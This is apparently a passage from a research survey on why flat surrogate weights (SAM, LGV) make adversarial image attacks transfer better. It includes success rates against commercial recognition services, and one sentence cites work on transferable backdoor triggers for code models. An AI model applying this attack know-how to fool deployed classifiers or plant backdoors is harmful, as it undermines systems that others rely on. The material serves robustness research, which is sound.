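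Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, work out the trace exactly for the last convolutional layer of a common type of network. For one image, it is

tr(H) = ‖φ‖₂² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the layer's average input and pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. Doubling φ and halving the layer's weights leaves every probability unchanged but makes the trace four times as large. Taleghani and colleagues correct for this with a measure of relative flatness, and they report that it correlates strongly with how well networks do on new images. They also propose it as a signal for when to stop training.

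An attacker could try using the same signal to choose a checkpoint without validation models. But Taleghani and colleagues study accuracy, and the role of flatness is disputed even for accuracy. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found no strong correlation between flatness and generalization, particularly in large networks, as Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) recount in *Transferability Bound Theory*.

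### What else SAM changes

Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma argue in a 2023 paper that SAM and similar methods do not improve generalization through low sharpness alone. They describe cases in which some of the flattest solutions do badly on new data but the training method still finds a good one, so something other than flatness must lead it there. Gubri and colleagues leave for future research how such secondary effects relate to transfer.

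One of these effects, greater robustness to small perturbations, could bring back the feature-based view. Zeming Wei and colleagues reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that networks trained with SAM resist such perturbations better than ordinary networks, but far less well than adversarially trained ones. If SAM makes a network rely more on robust features, it may improve transfer for the same reason that slight adversarial training does.

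The gradients of SAM surrogates suggest that SAM is not just a mild form of adversarial training. Adversarial training makes a surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets, and a mild form should do the same, but SAM makes them more similar. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that networks trained with adversarial training or input-gradient penalties agree especially well with one another, which they attribute to these methods acting directly on the network's response to images.

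SAM may also change how many features a network uses. Jacob Springer, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Aditi Raghunathan argued in 2024 that SAM suppresses features the network has already learned well, which lets the network learn others. A surrogate that uses more features would share some with a wider range of targets, which could explain the better gradient agreement. However, their study is about generalization and does not measure transfer attacks.

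The altered CIFAR-10 sets of Ilyas and colleagues would allow a direct test of whether SAM improves transfer by favoring robust features. In one of these sets, D_rand, robust features carry almost no information about the labels, so SAM could gain little by favoring them. If SAM still made attacks from a surrogate trained on D_rand transfer much better, its benefit would have to come from something else.

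LGV provides some evidence that SAM's side effects are not essential to better transfer, because it reaches flat weights without SAM. At 4/255, attacks on the mean of the LGV weights fooled ten ImageNet targets 38.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 48.8% for l-SAM. So two different methods of finding flat weights both produce much better surrogates. But LGV's high learning rate also has side effects, which may overlap with SAM's.

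### Do flat weights smooth the loss around images?

The surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis needs one more step, from flat weights to wide loss peaks around adversarial images. Even a simple classifier shows that this step can fail. Suppose that a network has one layer with weights w, gives an image x the score w · x, and assigns the true class the probability p. The largest curvature of its loss is

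- p(1 − p) · ‖x‖₂² when the weights change, and
- p(1 − p) · ‖w‖₂² when the image changes.

If the image has length 1 and the score is half the length of the weights, doubling that length has opposite effects in the two spaces:

| Length of w | Probability of the true class | Curvature in weight space | Curvature in input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.68 |

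The network with the larger weight norm is flatter in weight space because it is more confident, but its loss has higher curvature with respect to the input image. Deep networks are more complicated, so experiments are needed to determine the size and even the direction of the effect.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues started from an earlier proof that penalizing a network's gradients in weight space also penalizes its gradients in input space to some extent. To find out how large this effect is, they trained surrogates with SAM and ER at five strengths each and measured the curvature of the loss around images. Both methods generally made the surrogates smoother than standard training did. The effect, which they call "marginal and unstable", was much weaker than that of penalizing input gradients directly, particularly on CIFAR-10, and varied more between runs.

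On CIFAR-10, SAM beats the much smoother surrogates trained with input gradient regularization, so input smoothness can't be the main reason it does so well there. On ImageNette, those surrogates beat SAM, so smoothness seems to matter more.

The loss plots in *LGV* suggest the opposite, because they show much wider peaks for the LGV networks than for the ordinary one. However, these plots compare one ordinary network with the combined loss of many LGV networks, and combining losses widens peaks by itself. Suppose each network has a peak of height 10 and width 0.1, and the peaks' positions vary between networks with a standard deviation of 1. The average loss then has a single peak with a height and width of about 1.

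A second experiment in *LGV* avoids this problem. Gubri and colleagues moved the weights step by step from the ordinary network to the mean of the LGV weights and attacked the single network at each point. Near the LGV mean, the surrogate's loss was flatter in weight space, and the adversarial examples caused a higher loss on the targets. This links flatness to better transfer without averaging losses, although other properties of the network also change along the way.

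The smoothness measurements and the loss plots also cover different parts of the input space. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured curvature at unaltered images, while the hypothesis is about the loss peaks that an attack climbs. SAM could widen those peaks while barely smoothing the loss around the original images. To test this, researchers would need to measure curvature at the adversarial examples of individual SAM and SGD networks.

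### Looking for wide peaks directly

An attacker can also search for a wide peak without changing the surrogate. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), which Zeyu Qin and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for an altered image x′ whose loss stays high even after the worst small change n:

maximize over x′: min over ‖n‖∞ ≤ r of L(x′ + n; y, w)

The altered image must stay within the perturbation budget, and r sets the size of the neighborhood. Each attack step has two parts:

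1. Starting from the current image, take several small steps down the loss to find a nearby point where the attack is weak.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, and use it to move the image toward a higher loss.

RAP applies SAM's method to the image instead of the weights and reverses its direction. It finds low losses near the current image and raises them, whereas SAM lowers the high losses it finds near the current weights.

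Penalizing gradient norm (PGN), from Zhijin Ge and colleagues in 2023, instead rewards a high loss and subtracts a penalty for large gradients near the image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe the difference between the two attacks in terms of what each keeps small within a radius r of the altered image:

- RAP: the largest drop in the loss.
- PGN: r times the largest gradient, which limits how fast the loss can change.

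### Adding SAM to RAP

If flat weights improve transfer only by widening the loss peaks around images, the benefits of SAM and RAP should largely overlap. Gubri and colleagues ran RAP on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on one trained with l-SAM. They used five inner steps and a neighborhood two thirds the size of the perturbation budget, and averaged success over ten ImageNet targets.

| ε | Surrogate | I-FGSM | RAP | Gain from RAP |
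|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Ordinary | 7.3% | 11.5% | 4.2 |
| 2/255 | l-SAM | 25.2% | 30.1% | 4.9 |
| 4/255 | Ordinary | 17.8% | 26.2% | 8.4 |
| 4/255 | l-SAM | 48.8% | 56.2% | 7.4 |
| 8/255 | Ordinary | 35.4% | 42.8% | 7.4 |
| 8/255 | l-SAM | 69.0% | 74.7% | 5.7 |

At 4/255, switching the surrogate from the ordinary network to l-SAM adds 31 points to I-FGSM and 30 points to RAP, so RAP helps nearly as much on l-SAM as on the ordinary network. Gubri and colleagues conclude that SAM and RAP improve different things. They say SAM gives the surrogate a more generic representation of images, and RAP keeps the adversarial example from overfitting to the surrogate's particular representation.

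This result counts against the paper's misalignment hypothesis. If l-SAM's benefit came mainly from wide peaks, RAP should have given the ordinary network much of the same benefit, but it closes only about a quarter of the gap at 4/255. RAP may be bad at finding wide peaks, since it searches each neighborhood with only a few steps. The ordinary network may also have few wide peaks to find. If neither explanation holds, the results suggest that most of l-SAM's advantage comes from what the surrogate has learned.

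In these tests, adding momentum to I-FGSM worked slightly better than adding RAP's search for wide peaks, at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Momentum needs no such search, yet at 4/255 it reached 26.8% on the ordinary network and 59.6% on l-SAM, both slightly above RAP.

At larger budgets, the evidence for wide peaks is stronger. Long, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*, compared RAP, PGN and their own attack, NHTR, at 16/255. NHTR penalizes curvature around the altered image, which they estimate from the loss at three points along a line in direction v:

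vᵀHv ≈ [ L(x′ + hv) + L(x′ − hv) − 2L(x′) ] / h²

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the image, and h is a small distance. Near a peak, the loss falls on both sides, so this number is negative. Minimizing it would make the peak sharper, so Long and colleagues push it up toward zero. In practice, NHTR maximizes a weighted average of the losses at the three points and repeats this for 20 random positions around the image.

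The table gives the size of the negative trace at the adversarial examples and the average success rate against five targets. The surrogate is an Inception v3.

| Attack | Curvature at the adversarial example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 12.5 | 53.8% |
| PGN | 9.3 | 64.1% |
| NHTR | 5.2 | 69.7% |

Attacks transfer better when the peak is flatter. In the same comparison, plain momentum reached 31.2%, well below RAP at this budget.

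Three attacks are too few to show that curvature explains the difference, especially since they also differ in how they sample around the image. ANDA, an attack that models uncertainty about the perturbation without explicitly optimizing for flatness, reached 63.6%, almost the same as PGN. With a ResNet-101 surrogate, ANDA reached 71.4%, compared with 69.3% for PGN. ANDA's examples may also lie on flat peaks, but the curvature comparison does not include them.

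### When a flat peak misleads

Fan and colleagues challenge the belief that flatter adversarial examples always transfer better. They prove a limit on how much the loss of an adversarial example can differ between the surrogate and the target. In outline, it is

(difference in loss)² ≤ model difference + gradient term + curvature term

averaged over images. The first term depends on how differently the two networks treat the original images. The other two depend on the first and second derivatives of the surrogate at the altered image. Fan and colleagues identify flatness with the gradient term alone, and conclude that it is not enough for good transfer because the curvature term can still be large.

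Their example, sin(x²), shows why a small gradient is a poor guide to flatness. Two of its peaks, at x ≈ 1.25 and x ≈ 2.80, have a height of 1 and a gradient of zero, so an attack that checks the gradient only at the top can't distinguish them. But the second peak is five times as curved. Moving 0.3 to the right reduces the function to 0.67 from the first peak and to −0.20 from the second.

The result counts less against the flatness view than it seems to, because most people would call the second peak sharp. It supports looking for low curvature as well as a small gradient. It also can't show that any particular flat example will transfer badly, since it only gives an upper bound on the difference in loss.

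Fan and colleagues' own attack, TPA, penalizes the gradient at random points around the altered image. If the gradient is close to zero at all these points, the curvature must be low too. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, TPA fooled a vision transformer 93.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for RAP. Their main comparison does not include PGN, so we can't tell from it how much the curvature term adds to an attack that already penalizes gradients.

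Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe another way flatness can be misleading, which they call "deceptive flatness". An adversarial example can lie on a small flat patch with steep slopes just beyond it. PGN's penalty is low on the patch, so the attack may stop there, even though a modest shift between the surrogate's loss and the target's would put the example on the slope. RAP can also get stuck there if it searches too small a neighborhood. Their attack combines the PGN and RAP measures to make getting stuck less likely, and it outperformed six earlier attacks on ImageNet images.

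Whether a peak counts as flat therefore depends on how far from it the attacker checks. Long and colleagues got the best transfer when they sampled points up to three times the perturbation budget away from the adversarial example. This resembles the finding that SAM makes better surrogates with an unusually large ρ. In both input space and weight space, checking too small a neighborhood can miss steep slopes that matter when the attack is applied to the target model.

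A flat loss peak can also be too low to fool the target. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, found that PGN widens the loss peak but reduces its height. If a very wide peak has a loss of only 1, the target still gives the true class a probability of about 37% and may well classify the image correctly. Niu and colleagues therefore use the gradient at each sampled point to choose the direction of the next one, to guide the attack toward flat areas with higher loss.

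How much loss an attack can give up for a flatter maximum probably depends on the perturbation budget. Long and colleagues plotted the loss around adversarial examples for one image at 16/255. It reached about 28 near the example made with momentum, but only about 15 near the one made with NHTR, which transfers much better overall. At a loss of 15, the surrogate already assigns the true class a probability below one in a million, so the extra loss was of little use. At 4/255, an attack has much less room to raise the loss, so giving some up for flatness could do more harm.

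## Is one flat model enough, or are many weight samples needed?

An attacker can craft adversarial examples on one network in a flat region of the loss or on many networks sampled from that region. In *LGV*, Gubri and colleagues tried both with weights from the same training run. One flat network gave a little over half of the total improvement, and the variety of the samples gave the rest. This variety mattered most against targets unlike the surrogate. A single network trained with l-SAM comes much closer to matching a full LGV set, and adding LGV to it usually gains little.

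### The average, the noisy average and the full set

LGV's extra epochs at a high learning rate produce 40 networks. An attacker can use all of them, average their weights into a single network, or add fresh random noise to that average before each attack step. These are the ImageNet success rates at 4/255:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception v3 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
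| Starting network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 16.6% | 5.3% | 23.1% |
| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 12.2% | 50.3% |
| Average plus random noise | 90.2% | 49.9% | 47.4% | 13.5% | 55.8% |
| Full LGV set | 95.4% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 25.3% | 70.9% |

The weight-averaged network provides 27 of the 48 points that LGV gains overall. Its share of the gain is 79% against another ResNet-50, about half against DenseNet-201 and VGG19, and only about a third against Inception v3. The ResNet-50 share is probably somewhat inflated, because the full set of weight samples is already close to 100% there and can't score much higher.

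Adding noise to the averaged weights gains another five or six points, but the full set of weight samples still does better against every target. The way the weights vary therefore matters.

Flatness alone doesn't make a good surrogate either. The individual LGV networks are flatter than the starting network, but Gubri and colleagues found none that consistently transferred better. The average is flatter still, but it is not always the best single network. The best surrogate for targets in the ResNet family lay between 15% and 54% of the way along the straight line from the average back to the starting network. The loss also looks flat along that stretch, so this result is consistent with the flatness view, but an attacker limited to one network could do slightly better than the table suggests.

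### What the average leaves out

To a first approximation, attacking the average network is the same as attacking the whole set. The gap of about 20 points between them must come from what that approximation ignores. Write w̄ for the average weights, sᵢ for the variance of the collected weights along direction i, and cᵢ(x′) for the curvature of the loss in that direction when the network classifies the altered image x′. To second order, the average loss over the K networks is

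(1/K) · Σₖ L(x′; y, wₖ) ≈ L(x′; y, w̄) + ½ · Σᵢ sᵢ · cᵢ(x′)

If an image's loss is high only at the exact average weights, the curvature there is negative, so the second term steers an attack on the full set of weight samples away from that image, much as random weight noise does. An attack on the average network lacks this term and can overfit to that network's weights. Gubri and colleagues' loss plots show signs of this, since examples made on the full set lay on wider peaks than those made on the average.

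The formula also suggests why the choice of directions matters. Random noise spreads the variance evenly over all 25.6 million weights, while the 40 LGV weight samples vary in at most 39 directions, because their deviations from the average sum to zero.

### Random mixtures and principal components

To find out whether the 40 collected networks were special, Gubri and colleagues made new ones from random mixtures of their deviations:

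w = w̄ + (1/√K) · Σₖ zₖ · (wₖ − w̄), with each zₖ drawn from a standard Gaussian

The formula in the paper omits the factor 1/√K. Without it, the mixtures would lie about six times as far from the average as the collected networks do, so the experiment probably included a similar scaling.

The mixtures had a success rate of 70.0% over the eight targets, compared with 71.0% for the original set. They did slightly better against the ResNet-50 and about four points worse against Inception v1. So the space spanned by LGV's 40 networks contains many other sets that work about as well.

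The next test measured how much each direction in this space contributes:

1. Subtract the average from each of the 40 sets of weights.
2. Find the principal components of these deviations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the weights vary along them.
3. Keep only the first C components of each deviation and add the average back.
4. Attack the resulting networks, then repeat with a larger C.

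With C = 0, every network is identical to the average. With all the components, the original set returns.

For the ResNet-50 target, success rose almost in proportion to the variance kept, and the other ResNet-type targets followed roughly the same pattern. The second-order formula predicts this if the curvature is similar in every direction, because each component then contributes in proportion to its variance.

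For Inception v3, success also rose as more components were restored, but each one added about the same amount, regardless of how much the weights varied along it. DenseNet-201 and VGG19 fell between the two patterns. The directions in which a ResNet-50's weights vary most are therefore the most useful against other ResNets, but not against a very different architecture. They still did better than random noise against Inception v3, with a success rate of 25.3% compared with 13.5%.

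### Moving the deviations to another network

Gubri and colleagues then ran LGV from a second, independently trained ResNet-50 and added the deviations from that run to the first run's average. If the useful directions were specific to one solution, these deviations should have done no better than random noise.

| Target | Average plus noise | Average plus borrowed deviations | Average plus its own deviations | Share of the advantage over noise that remains |
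|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.4% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 78% |
| ResNet-152 | 71.9% | 81.5% | 85.3% | 72% |
| DenseNet-201 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 69.7% | 62% |
| VGG19 | 47.5% | 57.4% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Inception v3 | 13.4% | 18.7% | 25.4% | 44% |

The borrowed deviations outperform noise against every target, but they keep less of the advantage against targets less like the surrogate. Gubri and colleagues conclude that the LGV space has generic properties that help transfer, although it works best around its own solution.

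It is surprising that the deviations carry over to another network at all, because the units within a layer have no fixed order and two training runs usually place similar units in different positions. Adding one network's deviations to another therefore scrambles most of the detail about which weights change together, but preserves coarser information, such as how much the weights in each layer vary. The benefit of the borrowed deviations may come mostly from this difference in scale, since the random noise in the comparison had the same size for every weight.

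Results from Li and colleagues, who developed the Bayesian attack with fine-tuning, support this. When they replaced equal noise on every weight with a separate variance for each weight, the average success rate of their fine-tuned surrogate rose from 44.2% to 52.4% for the one-step attack FGSM. Correlations between weights added almost nothing, as in their earlier version. A useful control for LGV would add noise to its averaged weights, with a separate variance for each weight or layer. If this matched the full set of weight samples, the particular directions in weight space would matter less than *LGV* suggests.

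### Adding the deviations to an ordinary network

The deviations also help an ordinary network, but only when scaled down. Gubri and colleagues added borrowed deviations to an ordinary ResNet-50, multiplied by a factor γ:

w₀ + γ · (w′ₖ − w̄′)

Here w₀ is the ordinary network, and w′ₖ and w̄′ are the weights and average from the other LGV run. Scaling the deviations by 0.5 worked best for all eight targets. At full size, success was 32.8 points lower on average, because the deviations moved the weights out of the low-loss region.

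The best noise level is also twice as large for the LGV average (σ = 0.01) as for the ordinary network (σ = 0.005). A flatter solution lets the attacker sample weights farther away before the resulting networks stop being useful. The curvature measurements imply an even larger difference. The loss rises with the square of the distance times the trace of the Hessian, and the ordinary network's trace is almost nine times as large, so its loss should rise by the same amount at about a third of the distance.

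Combining these results separates the effects of flatness and variety. The success rates are averages over the eight targets:

| Center | No deviations | Borrowed deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 23.1% | 40.7% |
| Average of the LGV weights | 50.3% | 64.6% |

Moving to the flatter center adds 24 to 27 points, and the deviations add 14 to 18. Each helps with or without the other, so neither alone explains LGV's success. Part of the flat center's benefit may come from other effects of the high learning rate.

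### Starting LGV from an l-SAM network

The average of the LGV weights may not be the best test of what one flat network can do. In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues tested both LGV and l-SAM on ten ImageNet targets, and a single l-SAM network did better than the LGV average at every budget:

| ε | Ordinary network | LGV average | l-SAM network | LGV set from the ordinary network | LGV set from the l-SAM network |
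|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7.3% | 17.9% | 25.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| 4/255 | 17.8% | 38.7% | 48.8% | 53.5% | 54.7% |
| 8/255 | 35.4% | 60.2% | 69.0% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

One l-SAM network performs as well as the full LGV set at the smallest budget and is three to five points behind at the larger budgets. A single network can therefore perform nearly as well as many, although it takes more computation to train.

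On average, combining LGV with l-SAM adds little, and at 2/255 LGV does not improve the l-SAM network at all. The effect varies by target. At 4/255, starting LGV from an l-SAM network instead of an ordinary one raises success against Inception v1 from 49.3% to 56.8% and against VGG19 from 64.4% to 70.3%, but lowers it against the ResNet-50 from 93.3% to 88.7%. It also lowers success against ResNet-152 and the vision transformer ViT-B.

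### Overlap, or SGD undoing SAM?

The small gain could mean that either method, LGV or SAM, leaves the other little to improve, or that LGV's collection phase undoes SAM's effect. Gubri and colleagues raise the second possibility and suggest adapting the collection phase to SAM.

Their results with other techniques favor the second explanation. Ghost networks, for example, vary the surrogate only during the attack, without changing its trained weights. With ghost networks at 4/255, the l-SAM surrogate still leads the ordinary one by 25 points (52.8% to 27.8%). With LGV, the lead shrinks to about one point. This evidence is only suggestive, because ghost networks improve the ordinary surrogate much less than LGV does.

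Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations more directly on CIFAR-10. They started from networks trained with ordinary SGD, with SAM, or with SAM plus a penalty on the input Jacobian (JR). They then collected LGV weights at a constant learning rate of 0.05, using each of the three training methods for the collection as well. These are the success rates of targeted attacks on a DenseNet-121 at 4/255:

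| Starting network | No LGV | LGV collected with SGD | LGV collected with SAM | LGV collected with SAM and JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4% | 53.4% | 65.7% | 68.1% |
| SAM | 55.8% | 51.3% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
| SAM and JR | 64.5% | 60.2% | 67.6% | 70.0% |

Collecting weight samples with SGD makes the SAM surrogate worse, while collecting them with SAM makes it better. The drop from 55.8% to 51.3% is about the size of the variation between training runs, but success also fell for every other combination of target, budget and attack goal tested. In untargeted attacks at 4/255, average success over four targets was 76.0% for the SAM surrogate alone, 70.4% after collecting with SGD and 80.6% after collecting with SAM.

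If LGV and SAM were only substitutes, combining them might gain nothing but should not do harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM reaches a basin whose networks transfer better and that SGD at a high learning rate then leaves that basin. The table supports this, because the collection method matters more than whether the starting network was trained with SAM. The network trained with SAM and JR keeps more of its advantage under SGD, so the collection does not erase all the effects of the starting network.

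This would also explain why LGV helps l-SAM on ImageNet but hurts SAM on CIFAR-10, if SGD collection brings any starting network to about the level it would reach from an ordinary one. That level is 53.5% on ImageNet at 4/255, above l-SAM's 48.8%, and 53.4% in the CIFAR-10 table, below SAM's 55.8%. Measuring sharpness throughout the collection would show whether the loss of flatness is responsible.

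The gains from SAM and LGV also partly overlap. Even when the LGV weights are collected with SAM, LGV adds only about 8 points to the SAM surrogate in the table, less than half of the 17 points that ordinary LGV adds to the ordinary surrogate.

On ImageNet, the fine-tuning method of Li and colleagues comes close to the combination that Gubri and colleagues proposed. Like LGV, it trains for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.05, but it uses a loss similar to SAM's. With a budget of 8/255, its average success rate over ten targets was 56.1%, compared with 45.2% for LGV, even though Li and colleagues strengthened LGV by attacking five of its networks at each step instead of one. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, the rates were 83.4% and 79.4%. The two methods also differ in batch size, weight decay and how they sample the weights, so the SAM-like loss may not account for the whole difference.

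An experiment with their later method, which also adds noise to the image, better isolates the effect of the loss. Even a small flatness term raised the success rate from 47.7% to 50.7%. Flatter weights therefore still help an attack that already samples many networks, at least when fine-tuning does not also prepare the surrogate for changes to the image.

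## How far the gains extend across targets, attacks and defenses

Almost all the success rates so far come from attacks on undefended convolutional networks trained on the same images as the surrogate. Researchers have also used improved surrogates to attack vision transformers, commercial services and networks with defenses. Surrogate training still affects success rates against these targets, but the best training method is often different.

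### Vision transformers as targets

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention layers, whereas a convolutional network scans the image with small filters. When Gubri and colleagues attacked two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-S, transfer from the ResNet-50 surrogate leveled off after the second learning-rate cut. Against the eight convolutional ImageNet targets, it peaked and then fell.

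| ResNet-50 surrogate | ViT-B/16, 4/255 | Swin-S, 4/255 | ViT-B/16, 8/255 | Swin-S, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, last checkpoint | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| SGD, early stopping | 2.2% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| l-SAM | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 19.0% |
| Slight adversarial training | 17.4% | 16.8% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| l-SAM with input resizing | 14.2% | 19.0% | 34.7% | 48.7% |

These rates are too low to show that early stopping has no effect. Over all ten targets, it raised success at 4/255 by only about an eighth. The same relative gain against ViT-B/16 would be 0.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.4 points for 1,000 images at that success rate.

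l-SAM multiplies success against the transformers by between 2.2 and 2.8, much like its effect on the average of all ten targets (2.7 times at 4/255). The relative gain therefore does extend to transformers, but more than nine out of ten attacks still fail at the smaller budget. Training for flat weights mostly fails to supply whatever makes slight adversarial training so much better against them.

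Cutting the image into patches probably doesn't remove the early-stopping gain. One of the CIFAR-10 targets, a ConvMixer, also works on patches but processes them with convolutions. The success rates against it, inferred from the published averages, are about 44% for attacks made with the surrogate's last checkpoint, 63% with its early checkpoint and 78% with a surrogate trained using l-SAM.

### Combining l-SAM with other attack techniques

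An attacker rarely has to choose between a better surrogate and a better attack algorithm. Gubri and colleagues ran nine techniques on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on one trained with l-SAM. Besides RAP and LGV, these were the four already described (momentum, input resizing, ghost networks and the skip gradient method) and three others:

- Scale invariance (SI) averages the gradients of several copies of the image with rescaled pixel values.
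- Variance tuning (VT) smooths each gradient using gradients at nearby points.
- Nesterov momentum (NI) computes the gradient a little farther along the direction in which the attack is already moving.

Each cell gives the average success over the ten ImageNet targets, first for the ordinary surrogate and then for l-SAM.

| Technique | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM alone | 7.3% / 25.2% | 17.8% / 48.8% | 35.4% / 69.0% |
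| Input resizing | 22.1% / 42.0% | 47.0% / 72.5% | 69.4% / 86.9% |
| Momentum | 12.3% / 32.0% | 26.8% / 59.6% | 46.3% / 78.3% |
| Variance tuning | 10.5% / 31.9% | 24.9% / 59.4% | 43.0% / 78.5% |
| Scale invariance | 10.8% / 28.8% | 26.9% / 56.7% | 49.9% / 77.2% |
| Ghost networks | 12.9% / 28.8% | 27.8% / 52.8% | 46.5% / 71.0% |
| Skip gradient method | 11.7% / 24.3% | 29.3% / 51.5% | 55.6% / 76.2% |
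| Nesterov momentum | 8.3% / 20.6% | 22.3% / 46.5% | 43.9% / 70.5% |

At 4/255, l-SAM improved all seven of these techniques against all ten targets. Input resizing on the ordinary network reaches 47.0%, close to the 48.8% for l-SAM without resizing, so an attacker who can't retrain a surrogate can get a similar benefit by changing a few lines of the attack. Using both is better than either alone, at 72.5%.

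Some techniques that help an ordinary surrogate make attacks from a better one less successful. Nesterov momentum lowers l-SAM's success at the two smaller budgets, and the skip gradient method lowers it slightly at 2/255. Ordinary momentum, by contrast, adds 11 points to l-SAM's success at 4/255 and 9 to the ordinary surrogate's. Ordinary momentum barely helped Miller and Vosoughi's best early ResNet18 checkpoint, perhaps because attacks from that checkpoint already left the targets with little accuracy to lose.

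The size of the gain also depends on the budget. With input resizing, l-SAM's lead is 20 points at 2/255, 26 at 4/255 and 18 at 8/255. The lead shrinks at the largest budget because the attack has little room left to improve against convolutional networks. It succeeds more than 98% of the time against seven of the eight and 90.4% of the time against Inception v3. Almost 90% of the remaining failures are against the two transformers.

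The advantage of SAM surrogates extends beyond I-FGSM. Zhang and colleagues found similar results with their own SAM surrogates on CIFAR-10. With a momentum attack at 4/255, the success rate against a ResNet-50 rose from 58.4% with an ordinary surrogate to 82.3% with a SAM surrogate. With AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks for testing robustness, it rose from 41.2% to 66.1%.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) scores each adversarial example by how well it transfers, and reports that the share of highly non-transferable examples drops sharply when the networks are trained with SAM.

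### Comparing like with like

Transfer attacks often combine several techniques, which makes it hard to tell which one causes an improvement. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sorted attacks into five categories and compared those within each category at equal settings. One category covers methods that refine the surrogate, separate from methods that vary the image or stabilize the gradient. Gubri and colleagues followed this practice when they compared l-SAM with other training methods before combining it with other techniques.

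Comparing attacks under equal settings can change their ranking. Papers on input transformations had often given the newer method more transformed copies of the image at each step. When Zhao and colleagues gave all five methods the same number of copies, random resizing, the oldest, beat all the others. They also found that momentum attacks peak within about ten steps and can get worse with more. Gubri and colleagues used 50 steps by default, so their results may understate how well momentum can work.

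Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with the same per-pixel limit can differ dramatically in how visible they are. This could also affect comparisons of surrogates. I-FGSM pushes a pixel steadily to its limit only if the gradient there keeps its sign, so a smoother surrogate may change more pixels by the full amount. Part of its advantage would then come from a larger overall perturbation. This can't fully explain LGV's advantage, because LGV also works under a limit on the perturbation's overall length, but Gubri and colleagues tested l-SAM only with the per-pixel limit.

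### Commercial image-recognition services

Zhang and colleagues attacked Amazon's AWS Rekognition as well as Baidu's and Alibaba's services, and they used many kinds of surrogate besides adversarially trained ones. The table gives untargeted success rates at 8/255 and 16/255.

| ResNet-50 surrogate | AWS | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9.4% / 13.4% | 30.0% / 53.8% | 18.6% / 52.2% |
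| CutMix | 8.0% / 10.8% | 19.4% / 35.0% | 12.4% / 29.2% |
| SAM | 10.2% / 16.4% | 37.2% / 59.2% | 36.2% / 68.2% |
| Input gradient regularization (IR) | 10.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 60.0% | 48.8% / 86.0% |
| SAM with IR | 11.0% / 28.4% | 54.2% / 63.8% | 55.8% / 93.4% |
| SAM with JR | 11.4% / 16.2% | 45.8% / 61.2% | 48.0% / 79.0% |

At 8/255, combining SAM with an input gradient penalty (IR) triples the success rate on Alibaba's service and nearly doubles it on Baidu's. IR alone beats SAM alone on both, as it did on the ImageNette networks in the lab. On AWS at 8/255, the choice of surrogate makes no clear difference. The published rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test images. With that many, a gap of two points could easily be chance.

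On AWS, targeted attacks from the standard surrogate appear to succeed 23.0% of the time at 8/255, more than twice as often as untargeted ones. That can't happen with a classifier that returns one label, because an image given the chosen wrong label is also misclassified. These services can return several labels per image, so a targeted attack presumably only has to add a label, while an untargeted one has to remove the correct one. The rates are useful for comparing surrogates with each other, but they aren't comparable to ordinary success rates.

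Mao and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a large 2022 study of real services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study found that properties of the surrogate interact chaotically, leaving attackers with little but trial and error. It also found no strong correlation between transfer and either adversarial training or data augmentation.

Zhang and colleagues reply that the strength of adversarial training matters, since light training helped and strong training hurt. Against Baidu at 8/255, the rates for light and strong training average 30.2%, close to the standard surrogate's 30.0%. A study that grouped all adversarially trained surrogates together could therefore miss both effects.

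This doesn't settle the disagreement over augmentation, which lowered success in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their surrogates shared an architecture and differed mainly in training, which makes a single effect easier to see. An attacker who must also choose an architecture and a dataset may still find the results hard to predict. The test included neither early-stopped surrogates nor LGV, so the case for using them against commercial services is still indirect.

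Attackers of code models face a similar problem when they cannot see the training data. The 2026 paper *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* uses surrogates trained with SAM to find backdoor triggers that work across datasets.

### Adversarially trained targets

Zhang and colleagues also used ResNet-18 surrogates to attack VGG16 networks given light adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with L2 budgets of 0.01 and 0.05.

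| Surrogate training | Target trained with 0.01 | Target trained with 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.3% | 22.5% |
| Explicit gradient regularization (ER) | 77.1% | 40.4% |
| SAM with JR | 89.2% | 47.1% |
| Same adversarial training as the target | 77.0% | 69.6% |

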